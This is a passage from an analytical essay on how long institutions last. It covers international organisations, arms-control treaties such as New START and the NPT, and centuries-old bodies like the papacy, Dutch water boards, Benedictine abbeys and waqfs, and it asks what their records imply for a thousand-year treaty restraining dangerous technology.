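An international organisation's yearly risk of ending is highest in its first three decades and levels off at about 50 years, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 still existed in 2015. If they had ended at the average rate for each decade, only about 15% would have lasted until 2010. Age may have strengthened them, but most of the long-term survivors do technical work, so this could be another case of sorting, in which sturdier kinds of organisation outlast the rest. Even the pre-1900 group had a yearly risk of about 1 in 150, roughly 65 times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

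To separate the effects of different features, she used a Cox model, which works like the survival model for constitutions but does not assume how the hazard changes with age. Each extra member state is associated with a hazard about 3% lower, and ten extra members with one about 27% lower. But she counted members at the end of an organisation's life, or in 2015 if it still existed. Organisations gain members when they are succeeding and lose them when they are failing, so part of this association probably reflects the effect of success on membership.

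How long an organisation lasts also depends on its task. Technical organisations had a hazard about 40% lower than economic ones. When succession and merger count as survival, a security organisation was nearly four times as likely to end as a technical one. This is discouraging for efforts to reduce existential risk, because a body that restrained states from using dangerous weapons would be a security organisation.

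Her results for geography are harder to interpret. She reports that European organisations were seven times as likely to end as global ones. But in the same model, organisations with geographically restricted membership had a hazard 95% lower than open ones, which contradicts her statement that open organisations survive better. Nearly all regional organisations restrict their membership, so both effects apply to them, and the sevenfold figure means little by itself. The simple totals are a better guide. Of the global organisations, 28% had ended, compared with 41% of the regional ones.

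### Staff, money and treaty design

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design helps it survive. Of their 150 organisations, 36 had died, another 16 had been replaced by new organisations and 9 had been absorbed into existing ones.

Staff size made the clearest difference to survival. Organisations with more than 50 staff had a 77–90% lower risk of dying at any given time than smaller ones, depending on which other factors the model included. Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that officials broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money when their organisation is in danger.

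The true effect of staff size on survival may be smaller. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 organisations, and most of the organisations without them had ended. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the sources. If some of the organisations that ended had been large, this would make small organisations look more likely to end. They also acknowledge that powerful states may invest most in the organisations they already want to keep.

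Debre and Dijkstra found that clauses letting members withdraw or amend the treaty had no significant effect on an organisation's survival, and neither did how loosely the treaty defined its task. But constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend. One reason for the difference may be that a government can usually leave an international organisation or stop paying for it, so it has less need to change the rules. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first decade or so, but less likely after that.

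Their model also showed no significant effect of war between members, which seems to contradict the waves of deaths. But with only 36 deaths, the estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from war cutting the hazard by two-thirds to war more than doubling it.

An independent income may help an organisation survive a crisis. The Bank for International Settlements, which still exists, was founded in 1930 to handle German war reparations and lost that main task within two years. In 1944 the conference that set up the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's abolition. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes the bank's survival partly to its ability to finance itself and partly to European central bankers, who found it useful and lobbied for it.

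### Organisations that exist on paper

An organisation that survives may still achieve very little. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such organisations "zombies". *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) cites her 2018 finding that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or kept operating without making progress on their tasks.

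Lifetime data count "zombie" organisations, which still exist but do little, as survivors, so they overstate how long organisations remain useful. Records may also differ on whether an organisation is active. Five North African states founded the Arab Maghreb Union in 1989. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because its plenary has not met since 2007, though it still has a secretariat. If a body set up to inspect dangerous laboratories met every few years but inspected nothing, most of these data sets would still list it as alive.

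### From the League of Nations to the United Nations

Lifetime data can also understate how long an organisation's work lasts, because a successor may carry it on. Dijkstra and Debre report that the United Nations took over the League of Nations' offices, library, archives and some of its money, and that about 200 League officials went to work for the UN. A League report of 1939 became the blueprint for the UN's Economic and Social Council. The International Labour Organization, founded alongside the League in 1919, continued as a UN agency.

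Other parts of the League lapsed, such as its system for protecting national minorities, which had no direct replacement. The UN's founders also replaced the League's rules for collective security with new ones that gave the great powers a veto.

The founders of the United Nations could have reformed the League of Nations instead of negotiating a new charter. But the Soviet Union was hostile to the League because it had been expelled in 1939, and the United States had never joined. According to Dijkstra and Debre, governments also wanted to give the new organisation a fresh start. The League's officials could do little to save it because Geneva was cut off during the war and many of them had moved to London, Montreal, Princeton and Washington.

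The gap of at least six years between the League of Nations and the UN applies to the League's main task, preventing war between great powers. Some of its technical work continued through the Second World War. Governments negotiated the UN largely during that war, when the League's failure was obvious.

### The oldest technical organisations

The Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine dates from 1815 and is the oldest international organisation still operating. The International Telecommunication Union began in 1865 as a telegraph union, followed by the Universal Postal Union in 1874 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in 1875. All four survived both world wars.

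Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives several reasons why organisations like these last. People need to send letters and agree on units of measurement whoever is in power, and these services have little effect on the balance of power. Once every country has adopted a standard, switching to another is expensive. The telecommunication union also had the advantage of coming first, and it eventually took over the work of several younger rivals.

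The Rhine commission's history has been less settled than its age suggests. After the First World War, the victors moved its headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg and added Britain and Italy, neither of which is on the Rhine. Its counterpart on the Danube, founded in 1856, could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules. These powers helped it survive several crises, but Germany declared it dissolved in 1940. The two commissions' fates differed more because of geography than design. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union controlled most of the Danube and refused to restore the old arrangement, whereas the Western Allies controlled the Rhine.

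Some efforts to reduce existential risk, such as sharing data on disease outbreaks, resemble what these organisations do and benefit nearly every country. Stopping a powerful state from building a weapon it wants is much harder, because that state gains by cheating on a treaty or leaving it. The long lives of the postal and telegraph unions are therefore weak evidence about how long arms-control treaties would last.

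### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His government also announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026, he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the main UN climate convention. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025.

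One member's departure does not usually end an organisation directly, unless fewer than three members remain. Taken literally, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimate implies that losing any member, whether the United States or Tuvalu, raises an organisation's hazard of ending by about 3%. This is implausible when one country pays much of the budget. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, but it shut in 1952. The United States, which paid more than half of its costs, had wanted it closed. Dijkstra and Debre add that it had by then largely finished its work in Europe. They also list an African coffee organisation that ended after a key member left.

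Large organisations have often survived the loss of American money. UNESCO's officials found ways to cope after the United States stopped paying in 2011. When the United States cut off the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other governments to give more, as Debre and Dijkstra describe. In a later paper, Dijkstra and Debre found that 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. They counted an organisation as major if it had at least 50 staff, strong powers such as a court, or at least half of all states as members. None of the 11 that met all three conditions had died. But even if each had existed for 70 years, their annual hazard could still be as high as 1 in 257 by the 3/N rule.

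On this evidence, the WHO and UNESCO will probably survive, and the organisations most at risk are small ones that relied on American money. Members whose interests have diverged may also replace an organisation instead of closing it, since Debre and Dijkstra found that disagreement among members makes an organisation more likely to be replaced but not more likely to die. These predictions assume conditions like those covered by the datasets, which end between 2014 and 2016. If the withdrawals are part of a larger shift in power, the death rates of the 1940s or 1990s may be a better guide than those of decades when fewer organisations died.

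An organisation can survive but do less. The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth and planned to cut nearly a quarter of its staff. That would leave it with thousands of employees, far above Debre and Dijkstra's threshold of 50, but with fewer people to watch for pandemics.

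## Arms-control agreements

Arms-control agreements are the closest parallel to a treaty against dangerous technology, because states that join them give up weapons they could build. Agreements that limited the main forces of rival powers typically lasted about 15 years. Bans on weapons that those powers valued less have lasted much longer, and most are still in force.

### How long seventeen agreements lasted

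The table counts an agreement as ended once it no longer bound the states it was mainly meant to restrain. By this test, the Open Skies treaty ended in 2021, when Russia followed the United States in withdrawing, although about 30 other countries still belong to it.

| Agreement | In force | End or present status | Years lasted | Immediate cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot (warships on the Great Lakes) | 1817 | In force | 209 so far | |
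| Washington naval treaty (battleships, aircraft carriers) | 1923 | Ended 1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice |
| First London naval treaty (cruisers, destroyers, submarines) | 1930 | Ended 1936 | 6 | Expired |
| Second London naval treaty (size of warships) | 1937 | Ended 1939 | 2 | War |
| Geneva Protocol (use of chemical and biological weapons) | 1928 | In force | 98 so far | |
| Antarctic Treaty (military activity in Antarctica) | 1961 | In force | 65 so far | |
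| Outer Space Treaty (nuclear weapons in orbit) | 1967 | In force | 59 so far | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1970 | In force; North Korea left in 2003 | 56 so far | |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, ABM (missile defences) | 1972 | Ended 2002 | 30 | United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | In force | 51 so far | |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, INF (ground-launched missiles) | 1988 | Ended 2019 | 31 | United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
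| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, CFE (tanks, artillery, aircraft) | 1992 | Ended 2023 | 31 | Russia withdrew and NATO members suspended it |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1994 | Ended 2009 | 15 | Expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | In force | 29 so far | |
| Mine ban, or Ottawa Convention (anti-personnel mines) | 1999 | In force; five states left in 2025–26 | 27 so far | |
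| Open Skies (observation flights) | 2002 | Ended 2021 | 20 | United States and then Russia withdrew |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011 | Ended 2026 | 15 | Expired |

The nine agreements that ended had a median life of 15 years. This leaves out the eight survivors, six of which have already lasted longer than any of the nine. Including them with the Kaplan–Meier method raises the median to about 31 years. Adding two short-lived agreements between Washington and Moscow, the SALT I interim agreement (1972–77) and the Moscow treaty (2003–11), would not change either median. All of these agreements are well known, and a sample that included obscure failures might have a lower median.

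The seventeen agreements have existed for about 760 years in total, with one ending for every 85 years. That is roughly 110 times the rate that would give an agreement a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. None has ended after its 32nd year, but the six that lasted that long have together existed for only about 350 years since then, and Rush–Bagot accounts for half of those years. By the 3/N rule, their annual risk of ending could still be as high as 1 in 117.

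Rush–Bagot is also weaker evidence than its age suggests. Britain and the United States agreed to it after fighting on the Great Lakes in the War of 1812. The terms, given in the Government of Canada's *Exchange of Notes Between the United Kingdom and the United States*, limited each side to one small warship on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. Either side could leave at six months' notice. The United States gave notice in 1864 but withdrew it before the six months were up. Letters in the Naval Marine Archive's *Rush-Bagot Agreement* show that by 1946 Canada and the United States both accepted that the detailed limits were out of date. They kept the agreement as a symbol of friendship and allowed naval training ships on the lakes. The agreement lasted because the two countries stopped being rivals, so for most of its life there has been little naval competition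 for it to restrain.

### The naval treaties between the world wars

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, then the most important measure of naval power. Britain and the United States could each have five tons of battleship for every three of Japan's. All five powers largely stopped building battleships for ten years and scrapped many that they had or were building. They deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, according to the official text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

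The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. The first London treaty closed this gap in 1930 for Britain, the United States and Japan, and extended the halt in battleship building to 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

Many Japanese officers considered the Washington ratio humiliating. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London terms against the advice of the naval staff, and a nationalist shot him that November. He died the following year, and opponents of the treaties took control of the navy. Japan then demanded equality with Britain and the United States and, when they refused, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Article XXIII required two years' notice, which the US government pointed out left Japan time to reconsider. The powers met in London again, but Japan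 walked out in January 1936.

Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty without Japan. They intended it to last until the end of 1942, but it allowed them to exceed its limits if a country that had not signed it did. In 1938, suspecting that Japan was building larger battleships, they raised the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Germany's invasion of Poland the next year ended what was left of the system.

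The 1930 London Naval Treaty included a rule with no end date that forbade submarines from sinking most merchant ships before the passengers and crew were in a place of safety. The rule failed in the Second World War, the first major war it was meant to govern. Germany had accepted it in 1936 but abandoned it soon after the war began, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

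### ABM and INF

The ABM treaty of 1972 restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to a few missile defences. Its logic was that if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

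By the late 1990s, many American politicians wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to negotiate changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. His successor, George W. Bush, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so Bush had less to fear from its response.

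The INF treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each side checked the other's work. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The treaty ended that August, and the United States tested a formerly banned type of missile within three weeks.

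The United States gave Russia's missile as its official reason for leaving the treaty, but China had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range. American officials who worried about China would have had a reason to leave even if Russia had complied. It's hard to say which concern mattered more, since both were reasons to leave.

### New START and what followed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

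Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped the required data exchanges. But both countries said they were still observing the limits, and the United States never accused Russia of exceeding them, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

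In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but a Putin adviser said the US never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused because its arsenal was much smaller. Russia replied that Britain and France should then take part too.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews, 2026) reports that negotiators also agreed to start new talks quickly. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that those talks had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday".

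Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Presidents Biden and Putin had used the same words in the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021), as had all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). The last limits on American and Russian arsenals lapsed between the 2021 statement and the Shenzhen meeting, so the leaders' agreement on the principle is poor evidence that they will agree on limits.

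### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the NPT, five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995, the members extended it indefinitely and promised stronger reviews, progress on disarmament and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension removed the risk that the treaty would lapse through inaction, but it also meant that the states without nuclear weapons could no longer bargain by threatening to let it expire.

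North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, during a dispute over inspections, it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other members have never settled whether its withdrawal was legally valid, and official counts of 191 parties usually still include it.

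Members review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) adds that earlier cuts to the draft had removed a call for a successor to New START and any mention of North Korea's weapons.

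The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail, and its president called the failure disastrous. But only four of the eleven review conferences have agreed on a full final declaration, and the treaty survived the earlier failures. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three each broke down over a single regional issue. Another state leaving the treaty would be a better warning sign, and Iran is an obvious candidate. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025.

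The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is better than its review conferences suggest. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet pressure on allies, and American promises to defend them, also kept the number down.

### Departures from the mine ban

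In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Poland's took effect on 20 February 2026.

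The Ottawa Treaty does not allow a country to complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. Ukraine has instead announced that it is suspending the treaty until the war ends. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that legal experts, the UN and the Canadian government do not think members can suspend it.

About 160 states remain in the mine ban, so it is still in force. But the five that left all border Russia, and they left when they thought they might need mines. Many of the remaining members face no threat of invasion, so staying is much easier for them. A ban on a more powerful weapon would have to survive similar fears in countries with more to lose.

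### Testing the explanations

A shift in power preceded most of the nine endings. The CFE treaty is the clearest case. It set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but the Pact dissolved before the treaty came into force, and several of its members later joined NATO. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left in 2023. Explaining the endings by shifts in power fits the earlier finding that international organisations end in waves when the balance of power changes. But this explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, because power is always shifting somewhere. Treaties can also survive large shifts. The ABM treaty lasted ten years after the Soviet collapse, and the NPT is still in force.

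Arms-control agreements can survive serious cheating. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and the convention is still in force. The convention has no inspectors, which helps explain both how the Soviet Union hid so much and why the treaty survived. Cheating seems to end an agreement mainly when the other side already has reasons to leave, as with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. If the other side wants to stay, the agreement may remain in force without preventing what it prohibits.

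Exit clauses alone explain little about why agreements end, because most of the surviving agreements have them too. Rush–Bagot has had one for two centuries, and its notice period gave the United States time to reconsider in 1864. Expiry dates matter more, since an agreement with one ends unless governments extend it. Three of the nine expired. But governments may choose short terms for the agreements they trust least, in which case longer terms would not have saved those agreements.

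New technology has more often let states avoid a treaty than made them leave it. New START did not cover Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo. In 1899, governments at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons were of little use for bombing. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and most of the great powers refused to renew it.

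Whether an agreement survived often depended on who won an election. Clinton tried to amend the ABM treaty, and Bush left it. Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties, while Biden extended New START two weeks after taking office. To last a thousand years, a treaty that any one of its main parties can end would have to survive every leader of each of those countries.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy plan an attack. They examine Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the two superpowers in the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they are only three settings.

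Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared a wide range of modern weapons technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. They argue that agreements are least likely where military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and the technology is widespread in the economy. Both conditions apply much more to biotechnology than to battleships.

Paul Scharre reviewed weapons bans from antiquity onwards in *Army of None* (2018). He concluded that bans tend to succeed when the weapon seems horrible but not very useful, and few countries need to cooperate. A weapon that brings a decisive advantage is unlikely to stay banned. The table fits this pattern, although a weapon's usefulness is easier to judge after a war than before one. These three works mainly explain whether states reach or respect an agreement, not how long a successful one can last.

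### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) is a popular example of a society that gave up a powerful weapon. Noel Perrin told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After Tokugawa Ieyasu won control, his government concentrated gunmaking in a few places and required gunsmiths to get permission for each order. Production fell, and samurai went back to the sword. Perrin attributed this partly to the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a farmer kill a skilled swordsman. He hoped Japan's example showed that people could give up nuclear weapons too.

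Historians of Japan dispute much of this. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes guns as common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The shogunate registered these guns and tried to control their use, but did not abolish them. The lords' armies also kept guns, and both sides used them in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Production may have fallen more because of peace than because of any decision to give up guns.

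The Tokugawa case is also better evidence for what a dominant government can do than for what a treaty can do, because one government had defeated its rivals, restricted foreign contact and faced no serious invasion for two centuries. Even so, the restraint depended on isolation. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the lords rushed to buy modern weapons, and in 1868 lords armed with imported rifles overthrew the shogunate.

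### A century without a decisive weapon

No agreement has yet succeeded for a hundred years in keeping a decisive weapon from rivals that could build it. This is partly because few agreements have had enough time. Nuclear weapons are only 81 years old, and governments signed very few arms-control treaties before the twentieth century.

The Geneva Protocol will have been in force for a century in 2028, but it bans only the use of chemical and biological weapons. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The great powers mostly refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War, when each had stocks ready for retaliation. Fear of retaliation and doubts about gas as a weapon probably restrained them at least as much as the protocol did. As far as anyone knows, the Outer Space Treaty has kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, but missiles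 on land and in submarines already serve the same purpose.

The NPT comes closest. Japan, Germany and several other members could have built nuclear weapons decades ago and have not. But many of these countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and the five nuclear powers in the treaty have kept theirs. If the NPT lasts until 2070 on these terms, it will have restrained most countries for a century.

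## Institutions that lasted many centuries

A few institutions have done recognisably the same job for five hundred years or more, much longer than most states, constitutions or arms-control treaties have lasted. They show that an institution can last that long, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people forget the many that failed.

| Institution | Task | How long | Main interruptions |
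|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imperial office | Ruling China | 2,132 years, to 1912 | More than five centuries of rival emperors in total |
| Papacy | Leading the Catholic Church | About 1,900 years so far | Rival popes from 1378 to 1417 |
| Japanese imperial house | Providing a sovereign and performing rites | About 1,500 years so far | Rival courts from 1336 to 1392 |
| Ise shrine | Rebuilding the shrine every 20 years or so | 1,336 years so far | More than 120 years without a main rebuilding |
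| Republic of Venice | Governing the city and its trade | Just over 1,000 years, to 1797 | None before the end |
| Dutch water boards | Maintaining dykes and drainage | About 800 years so far | None overall, but many mergers |
| Valencia's irrigation court | Sharing out river water | At least 590 years so far | None known |
| Törbel's commons, Switzerland | Managing pasture, forest and water | At least 543 years so far | None known |

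### Offices, dynasties and a republic

Rome has had a single bishop since about the middle of the second century. The papacy has survived long vacancies, including one of nearly three years that ended in 1271, after which the Church began locking the cardinals in until they chose a pope. French troops took Pius VI prisoner in 1798 and he died in captivity, but the cardinals met in Venice and elected a successor. The popes also governed much of central Italy for over 1,100 years, and they continued their religious role after losing that territory in 1870.

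The Japanese imperial family has lasted for many centuries, but regents and then shoguns governed in the emperor's name for most of the thousand years before 1868. In 1500, the court was so poor that a dead emperor lay unburied for about six weeks. This weakness may have helped the family last, because a warlord who could rule through an emperor had little reason to remove him. If the family's task was to govern Japan, it stopped doing so many centuries ago.

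In China, the office of emperor survived many changes of ruling family. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied the emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. The reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, regardless of how old an emperor was when he took the throne or how long he had already ruled. Each year, a reign had about a 7% chance of ending, and the average reign lasted about 14 years.

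The survival of an office can therefore be a poor guarantee that its policies will survive. At that rate of succession, a rule that each new emperor was free to repeal would face about 69 changes of emperor in a thousand years. As with Jefferson's laws that lapse every 19 years, the risk would accumulate. Even with a 1% chance of failure each time, the rule would have only about a 50% chance of lasting the whole period.

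Venice is one of the five longest-lived of the 168 empires in Ciliberti's data. A closed group of merchant families ran the republic for its last five centuries, and from 1268 they chose the doge, its head of state, through a long series of lotteries and votes that were hard for any one family to rig. Venice lost most of its overseas empire but kept its independence until 1797, when Napoleon threatened to attack and the ruling council voted to dissolve the republic.

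### A shrine, dykes and shared pastures

At Ise in central Japan, carpenters rebuild the main shrine buildings in new timber on the plot next door. The first rebuilding was in 690, and the 62nd was completed in 2013. Each round lets younger carpenters learn from older ones. But during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, both main shrines went without a full rebuilding for over 120 years, much longer than any carpenter's career. Nuns raised money to start again, and the builders had to rely on records and whatever knowledge remained. The gap did the shrines no lasting harm, but one that long among people guarding a dangerous pathogen could be disastrous.

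Dutch landowners began to form water boards in the Middle Ages to maintain dykes and drain land. The boards hold elections and raise their own taxes. Their number fell from about 2,600 in 1950 to 21 today, mostly because small boards merged. A data set of formal lifetimes would count more than 2,500 boards as having ended, although people maintained the dykes throughout. It would also omit the boards' worst failures. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, after which the government strengthened the dykes and the boards continued to operate.

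In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examined communities that had long shared resources anyone could overuse, including the irrigation communities of Valencia, Murcia and Alicante in Spain and the Alpine village of Törbel in Switzerland. Törbel's villagers have managed their irrigation channels since at least 1483, according to House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology*. A rule of 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Haller reports that similar organisations elsewhere in Switzerland have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

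Valencia's farmers elect the members of their water court, which hears disputes outside the cathedral every Thursday and usually decides them on the spot. The court traditionally dates from the tenth century, under Muslim rule, though the earliest surviving written rules for some of its canals are from 1435. If the tradition is right, the arrangements survived a Christian conquest in 1238, probably because the new rulers also needed the crops.

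### The Benedictine abbeys

These cases are famous because they lasted, so a better way to study longevity is to follow every institution of one kind in one region. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) traced all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, and found that they had lasted 604 years on average.

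They then left out the years before 1000, when the Benedictines were not yet a distinct order, and ignored temporary closures. If an abbey closed completely and later reopened, they counted it as two foundations. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

| Outcome | Foundations | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 so far |
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 568 |
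| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Closed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became another kind of religious house | 11 | 313 |
| Closed through loss of control, including hostile takeovers | 9 | 325 |

The average of 463 years is too low because 25 of the abbeys were still open. Allowing for these gives a rate of one ending every 555 years (125 endings in about 69,400 combined years). This is about half the rate at which Ciliberti's empires ended, but still 17 times the rate needed for a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

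Outside forces caused most of the closures, and they closed many abbeys at once. Protestant rulers shut many during the Reformation. In 1802 and 1803, German governments seized church property, largely to compensate princes for land lost to France, and more than 35 of the abbeys closed in those two years. A historian doing the same study in 1800 would have greatly underestimated the abbeys' risk of closing.

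About a quarter of the foundations (40) ended because of their own leaders or members. Rost and colleagues think this share is low because of how the abbeys governed themselves. Monks joined one house for life, had a say in running it and followed a common written rule, while the wider order supervised each abbey from outside. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare the abbeys with similar houses that had different rules. An abbey that a prince closed in 1803 might also have failed by itself later if it had stayed open. The researchers acknowledge that wealth and a bad reputation may have helped provoke some of the closures they attribute to outside forces.

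If internal failures had been the only danger, the hazard would have been about 1 in 1,700 a year, and about 56% of abbeys would have lasted a thousand years. Good internal government would therefore not have been enough, even without hostile princes. It also had costs. In the journal version of 2010, Rost and colleagues list groupthink, the danger of dictatorship and lifelong commitment among the drawbacks of copying monasteries. (Some planners of nuclear-waste sites have nonetheless looked to religious orders as a model.)

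### Endowments and their founders' wishes

An endowment is property whose income pays for a chosen purpose, often forever. The Islamic version is the waqf, which Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, traces to the eighth century. The founder permanently gave up land or buildings to support a service such as a mosque, school or fountain. A judge supervised the manager, who had to follow the founder's instructions exactly.

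People founded waqfs for selfish reasons as well as pious ones. Rulers often seized private fortunes but hesitated to take a waqf because it was sacred, so a rich official could protect his wealth by putting it into one and paying his family to manage it. In the 250 years before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, but judges blocked most of these attempts. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II did take hundreds of villages from waqfs in the 1470s, but his son gave them back.

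By the end of the eighteenth century, Ottoman waqfs had an estimated combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue, and many people had come to see them as corrupt and inefficient. Egypt's government nationalised all existing waqf land in 1812. From 1839, the Ottoman government put the empire's waqfs under a ministry, which spent their income on palaces, streetcars and foreign debt, among other things. Waqfs had been respected on religious grounds for a thousand years, which made them harder to confiscate but did not protect them when the government needed money.

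Waqfs could also drift from their purpose without being confiscated. Hurrem, the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent, founded one in Jerusalem in 1552 to run a soup kitchen for the poor, and gave it the income of 26 villages. Her instructions described the beneficiaries so loosely that almost any Muslim in the area could qualify, and by the eighteenth century some of the city's richest families and an Ottoman governor were drawing money from it. The government in Istanbul repeatedly cut the list of beneficiaries, but the managers put the notables back. Yet in 1789 the manager refused to hire a money changer, which would have been a sensible change, because Hurrem's instructions had not provided for one.

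Kuran argues that strict rules made this kind of abuse more likely because managers had to bend the law even to make reasonable changes, and people became used to seeing it broken.

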